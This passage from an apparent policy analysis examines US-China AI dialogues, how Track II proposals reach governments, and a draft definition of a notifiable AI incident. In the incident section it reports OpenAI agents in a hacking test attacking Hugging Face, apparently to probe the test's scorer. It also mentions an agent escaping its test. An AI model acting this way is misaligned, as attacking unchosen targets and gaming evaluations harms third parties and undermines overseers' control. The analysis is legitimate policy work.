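Supporters of confidence-building accept that binding limits are not achievable for now. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the US-China dialogue and its incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement, and suggests judging them by how well they reduce misunderstandings. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 helped the United States avoid miscalculations during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed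 forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical advice, without negotiation or discussion of export controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in China Daily's report that the two sides start by discussing incidents that are already public. This would be easy to arrange but would teach them little about unreleased models.

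A country could also try to reassure its rivals on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A president could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But a country far ahead in AI might gain so much by breaking the promise that embarrassment would no longer matter. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that such a lead is possible, because those rivals would need less reassurance.

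Barnett argues that governments that wait to impose binding limits may lose the ability to restrain AI at all, because chips are spreading, algorithms are improving and nobody can reliably confirm that a company has deleted a dangerous model. He proposes banning training above a set amount of computing power, moving large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restricting some research. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but admits that leaders are unlikely to accept similar checks on AI today.

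The research restrictions would probably be the hardest to verify. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but a government would have to let a rival's inspectors question people who may know military secrets.

A binding limit also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends that an AI limit run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when further development would be safe. A condition such as "experts agree that the risk is low" is tied directly to the danger, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether it has been met. A date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger. Finke gives more weight to measuring the danger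 accurately than to easy verification, though rivals that distrust each other might well prefer the opposite.

He would also let a country leave on four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. The notice would give the other countries some time to respond. But a country that intended to cheat would not give notice, so this protection works only if the others can find an undeclared data centre soon after construction begins.

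For now, Lewis seems right that the two governments should not negotiate a binding limit on AI training, because neither could confirm that the other was keeping it. They could still choose confidence-building measures that would make such a limit easier to verify later. Barnett suggests that they tell each other where their major data centres are. They could do this voluntarily in the current dialogue, and inspectors under any later treaty would need the same list.

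## How expert work reaches governments and developers, and how to tell whether it mattered

Private experts can write a good capability threshold or a workable inspection plan without any official using it. Researchers who study unofficial diplomacy call the missing step "transfer", the passage of an idea from private talks into official policy or company practice. The process is fairly easy to describe, but it is much harder to prove that an idea was transferred.

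### Routes into government

The most direct route is for a participant to take office, as Kissinger did after the 1967 meeting in Moscow. This route has not worked well for AI in Washington. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body. The White House pushed him out four days later because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

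Chinese experts can often advise the government without leaving their universities. Xue Lan is the founding dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chairs a national expert committee on the subject. Asia Society reports that the foreign ministry depends heavily on institutes like his because it has little technical capacity of its own.

Briefings are probably more common. Participants go home and tell officials what they heard, which doesn't require anyone to change jobs. But what officials learn depends on what the participants remember and whether the officials want to hear it.

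Draft text from experts is easier to trace. When Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, it credited the evaluator now called METR with originating the approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish frameworks with their own thresholds.

Experts can also put pressure on officials in public. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of machines far more intelligent than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed, VOA reported. Public pressure can get a quick response from an elected politician, but it is a poor way to convey a technical definition.

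### What helps an idea get through

Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia for her book *Talking to the Enemy* (2007). In her account, participants first change their own views, then adapt the ideas from the talks to politics at home, and finally the ideas reach official policy. The talks she studied were better at changing participants' views than at influencing policy. An American and a Chinese engineer might agree in an afternoon on how to test a model, but each would then have to persuade an employer, a lawyer and a ministry that took no part in the discussion.

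Esra Çuhadar compared Israeli-Palestinian talks on water with talks on Jerusalem in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009). She distinguished the talks' effects on how officials negotiate from their effects on what officials agree to. This distinction is useful because talks can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, private experts might teach two governments to describe a safety test in the same words, but the governments might still not agree to run one.

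Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has run many unofficial dialogues, discusses at length how to transfer their results to policymakers in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). Organisers who want to influence policy need to think early about who would use the results and which participants can reach those people. But participants very close to their governments may only repeat official positions. Herman Joseph Kraft, who studied unofficial talks in Southeast Asia, called this the "autonomy dilemma". Independent experts have more new ideas but fewer contacts who could act on them.

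Timing matters too, and organisers have little control over it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied US-China talks at the research organisation GovAI, lists several that collapsed because of unrelated crises, including the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A group that finishes a proposal during such a crisis may have to wait years, so it should write the proposal so that others can use it later.

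### A test of influence

Participants usually think their talks mattered, and officials rarely admit that an idea came from somebody else. Several people may also have the same idea at about the same time. Four questions help in judging a claim of influence.

1. Is there a dated document that shows the idea in the private talks before officials adopted it?
2. Does the official text share wording or numbers with it that two groups would be unlikely to choose independently?
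3. Does an official who made the decision, and gains nothing from saying so, credit the talks?
4. Is there another plausible cause, and would the decision have been different without the talks?

Some of these kinds of evidence are stronger than others. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that some talks influenced a decision. Participants might claim influence 90% of the time if the talks mattered and 60% of the time if they did not, so hearing the claim should raise the observer's estimate only to 60%. A memo with the same unusual wording might turn up 40% of the time if the talks mattered and 5% of the time if they did not. Finding one should raise the estimate to about 89%, while searching and finding nothing should lower it only to about 39%, because most such papers stay private.

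There is good evidence that METR influenced Anthropic, because Anthropic credited METR in writing at the time. The well-known claims about US-China talks have weaker support.

### Military contacts in 2023

Sarah Beran's account to KPBS is good evidence that the US government used Track II to float ideas for restoring military contacts, because she was a US official at the time and in a position to know. She now has some interest in Track II being seen as valuable, since she is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several such dialogues.

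Her account describes officials sending messages out through private experts. It doesn't show that the experts supplied the ideas. The agreement was not very new either. In August 2022 Beijing had cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, and Biden and Xi restored contacts in all three areas at their November 2023 summit. The negotiators probably found it harder to decide when and on what conditions to restart contacts than to think of which ones to restart.

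The timing also has another strong explanation. China had refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart while Li was under US sanctions, and dismissed him about three weeks before the summit. Both presidents also wanted the summit to produce results. Private talks may have made the negotiation quicker or less awkward, but the contacts would quite likely have resumed without them.

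### Nuclear weapons decisions in 2024

Jack Shanahan claims that the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons depended on private Track II talks. He took part in those talks but was not one of the officials who negotiated the statement.

The dated documents suggest another source, at least on the American side. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, and the Biden administration repeated the commitment that October in its Nuclear Posture Review. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. The two governments also had official talks, and Kimmel writes that they set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

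So Washington did not need to get the idea from the private talks in 2024. It might have picked it up from experts before 2022, because Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS had been discussing AI and national security since 2019. A paper from those years with similar wording would make the claim much stronger.

Private talks could have mattered more in Beijing. Chinese experts may have reassured officials that the commitment was not a trick to limit China's nuclear forces. This is plausible, but the evidence would be in Chinese files or Chinese officials' memories, and Shanahan's remark is no substitute for it. His claim that the agreement was "only possible" because of Track II is hard to reconcile with how little it required of either side. It seems reasonable to believe that the talks helped but to doubt that they were necessary.

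### A nuclear dialogue that lost its funding

Some private talks end before anyone can use their results. From 2004, the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, helped run a regular dialogue on nuclear weapons with Chinese experts. US and Chinese officials attended in a personal capacity, and one hope was that official talks would follow. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the dialogue had stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019.

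Officials might understandably have lost patience, because after fifteen years China still had not agreed to regular official talks on nuclear arms. But the timing was unfortunate, because in 2020 the same administration tried to bring China into arms control negotiations with Russia. China refused, and American officials set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs in Vienna. The private dialogue probably could not have persuaded China to join, but it could have given American officials a better idea of what to expect.

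American and Chinese experts met again in Shanghai in March 2024 to discuss nuclear weapons. Their governments had held official arms control talks the previous November, but China suspended those in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The private talks were vulnerable too, because they had depended on one government for money. The AI dialogues are somewhat less vulnerable because there are more of them. Concordia AI now counts 12 between China and the West, according to Kimmel, so one funder could not easily end them all.

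### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Asia Society reports that the American leaders of the Geneva talks in May 2024 came from the National Security Council and the State Department's technology office, and that the Chinese leaders came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Neither government chose arms control specialists to lead. The channel did not continue under President Trump. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of people with technical knowledge and authority, although Trump might have dropped his predecessor's project anyway.

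The United States and China resumed government talks on AI in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, but the United States issued no matching statement. Global Times reported that the two governments held their first exchange in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. Their leaders then agreed at the Washington summit to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

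Before the November summit, Chinese officials seem to have wanted a fairly detailed discussion. The commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) listed three subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, after speaking to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations and to leading participants in Track II. The governments would discuss how to classify AI risks, including what counts as "major". They would settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if a country doesn't report one. They would give other countries more of a say. State media run the account, so the article was probably meant partly as a message to Washington, but it is a useful guide to what private experts could draft.

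The summit in Shenzhen produced less than this. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, but in the same interview he spoke only of a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule is much broader, because using an algorithm to choose which drone to repair involves a military decision but not a major operation. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

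Trump's position is also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations. Yet he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. The two remarks are compatible if he would accept a few arrangements with Xi but not an international regulator. China, by contrast, is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. An expert proposal that gives the UN a large role will probably fail in Washington, while one limited to the United States and China will be harder to get accepted in Beijing.

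### Whether the November exchange took place

It isn't clear whether the promised AI exchange happened. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin was still reporting that the next exchange would take place that month. By early December there was no public confirmation that officials had met or postponed the meeting.

On 25 November, China's commerce ministry announced that a US-China working group on agriculture had met over the previous two days, according to Tin Tức's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc lần đầu họp nhóm công tác*. The lack of a similar announcement about AI may mean that the AI meeting was delayed, but the two governments might also prefer to keep it quiet. As UDN reported it, the September agreement gave them until the end of the year. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

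The same uncertainty applies to Bessent's promise to exchange testing practices, since there is no public evidence yet that either side has shared any.

Relations were worsening in the meantime. The United States had tightened its rules on chips and on remote access to computing power on 16 November. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", as reported in Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Kimmel thinks disputes over export controls should stay in economic talks so they do not spoil the discussion of AI safety. The governments have made this difficult by putting the AI dialogue inside their trade talks. This gives AI the attention of two powerful negotiators, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

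### The agencies that would receive a proposal

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test a model are not the people with power. Its analysis came before the September summit, but most of the problem remains.

| What a proposal needs | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can test models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association | CAISI has only voluntary access to companies' models; the Chinese association is a network and runs no tests itself |
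| Power over a model's release | No agency clearly has it | The Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services | The Chinese regulator specialises in content and data |
| Knowledge of cyber and security threats | National Security Agency; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Ministries of State Security and Public Security | These bodies have the most secrets and the least reason to share them |
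| Negotiators | Treasury | Vice premier He Lifeng, with the commerce and foreign ministries | Treasury has few AI staff; the Chinese negotiators do not control the security agencies |
| Access to the president | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; Ding Xuexiang, who oversees technology | The people closest to Xi may never attend the talks |

The job of coordinating this work in Washington was vacant for much of 2026. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". He may be able to settle disputes between agencies, but an intelligence chief is an awkward choice to oversee sharing test methods with China.

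A June 2026 executive order sets up a classified test of whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The administration kept the test secret because the threshold itself could reveal what American cyber forces can do. That is a fair concern, but it means American officials cannot tell their Chinese counterparts where their most important threshold lies. Officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into practice.

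Private experts could help by working on subjects that are still public, such as how to report the number of test runs or how to check an automated judge. They could also introduce American and Chinese testers to each other. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers even when both attended the same conferences. One of the most capable Chinese partners, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, so American lawyers would have to approve contact with it.

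### What former negotiators expect

Private experts tend to be more hopeful than people who have negotiated with China. Kimmel asked former officials who took part in US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, both for their value and for the likelihood of progress in official talks. He asked people involved in Track II talks on AI safety to do the same.

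Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries use. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost everything.

When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, four topics ranked highest: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; controls on models to prevent biological misuse; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

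There are probably few former negotiators to ask, so the exact rankings shouldn't carry much weight. The former officials may also have rated nuclear risk highly because the governments had already reached an agreement on it. But they have relevant experience, having watched more talks fail than the Track II group has. In 2023, for instance, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line about a suspected spy balloon, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping companies. Neither government trusted the other to judge its intent, so the agreement was almost impossible to enforce.

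These two failures suggest that the incident channel needs someone to answer the phone and rules that don't depend on what anyone intended.

### A definition of a notifiable AI incident

The governments have agreed to tell each other about incidents without publicly defining one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. An unofficial group could draft an answer in a few weeks. It might propose that a government must send a notice when an AI system appears to have entered, changed or disabled somebody else's computer system, without anyone having told it to attack that target, and at least one of these conditions applies:

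- the affected system is in the other country, or people in both countries rely on it;
- the affected system belongs to a government or runs critical infrastructure, in any country;
- nobody can confirm within 24 hours that the AI system has stopped.

The government would send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a credible sign of such an event, even if it did not yet know whose AI system was responsible. The notice would cover what the system hit, whether the event was continuing, and any technical details that would help the other side block it. A fuller account would follow within 30 days.

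The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the proposed definition because Chinese developers also publish models there. A definition that required damage in the other country could easily have missed it, because both companies are American. OpenAI had told its agents to carry out hacking tasks in a test, but not to attack Hugging Face, so the definition has to depend on whether anyone chose that target rather than whether anyone allowed hacking.

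The deadline depends heavily on when the 24 hours begin. If they had begun when OpenAI identified its agents, China would have received a notice by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. If they had begun with Hugging Face's disclosure, the deadline would have been 17 July. A notice by then would still have been too late to help stop the attack, but it might have prevented a misunderstanding afterwards.

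The agents' motive would have been a poor basis for the definition. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, but it published this more than six weeks after the attack began. A government that waited to learn whether an incident was malicious would have missed any useful deadline.

Other cases show where the definition is generous and where it is strict.

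| Event | Notice required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter an Australian government data portal | Yes | It belongs to a government |
| An agent escapes its test but the company stops it before it enters another system | No | Nobody outside was affected |
| Thieves steal a model's weights | No | No AI system carried out the intrusion |
| Trading programs cause a market crash by trading as instructed | No | They did not break into anything |
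| State hackers tell a model to attack a power station | No | A person chose the target |

The Australian case could cause an argument in Washington, because the United States would be telling China about a weakness in an ally's computers. It would make sense to let Australia repair the system first and to give China only a brief notice without technical details.

Excluding stolen models is the hardest choice to defend, since a stolen model could be very dangerous. But the thief might be the other government, and a company would not want to tell other thieves that its model was available. Excluding deliberate attacks is easier to justify because no government would report its own spying, though a government could attack a power station and then report it as an accident.

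This resembles a problem that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised before the Shenzhen summit. If American agents got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that it was not attacking. A real attacker could just as easily send a message that says "this was an accident". A notice that includes the agents' internet addresses and login details is more convincing because it helps the victim shut them out, which an attacker would usually not want.

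A much broader definition would produce too many urgent messages. If each of the 80 incidents that California's attorney general has counted led to one, officials might stop reading them carefully. Near misses could instead go into a summary every few months.

The main practical obstacle is probably domestic law. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, so Washington could not promise Beijing notice within 24 hours unless companies had to report faster. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, already require larger incidents to be reported within hours. Both countries would still need to decide who would answer the line. CISA and China's national emergency response team for computer networks would be better choices than the Treasury and a vice premier, because they handle incidents as part of their normal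 work. Both sides should also practise using the line, given what happened during the balloon crisis.

The governments could do little about a country that fails to report, despite the interest in penalties that Yuyuan Tantian describes. They could at least agree that if one side learns of a notifiable incident from the news, the other must explain within a week why it didn't report it.

A group that drafted such a definition could also make its influence easier to judge later by leaving a dated copy, and a list of the officials it briefed, with a university or another neutral body. A 24-hour deadline in the rules governments eventually adopted would prove very little, because regulators often choose 24 hours, but the same three conditions in nearly the same words would be much harder to call a coincidence.
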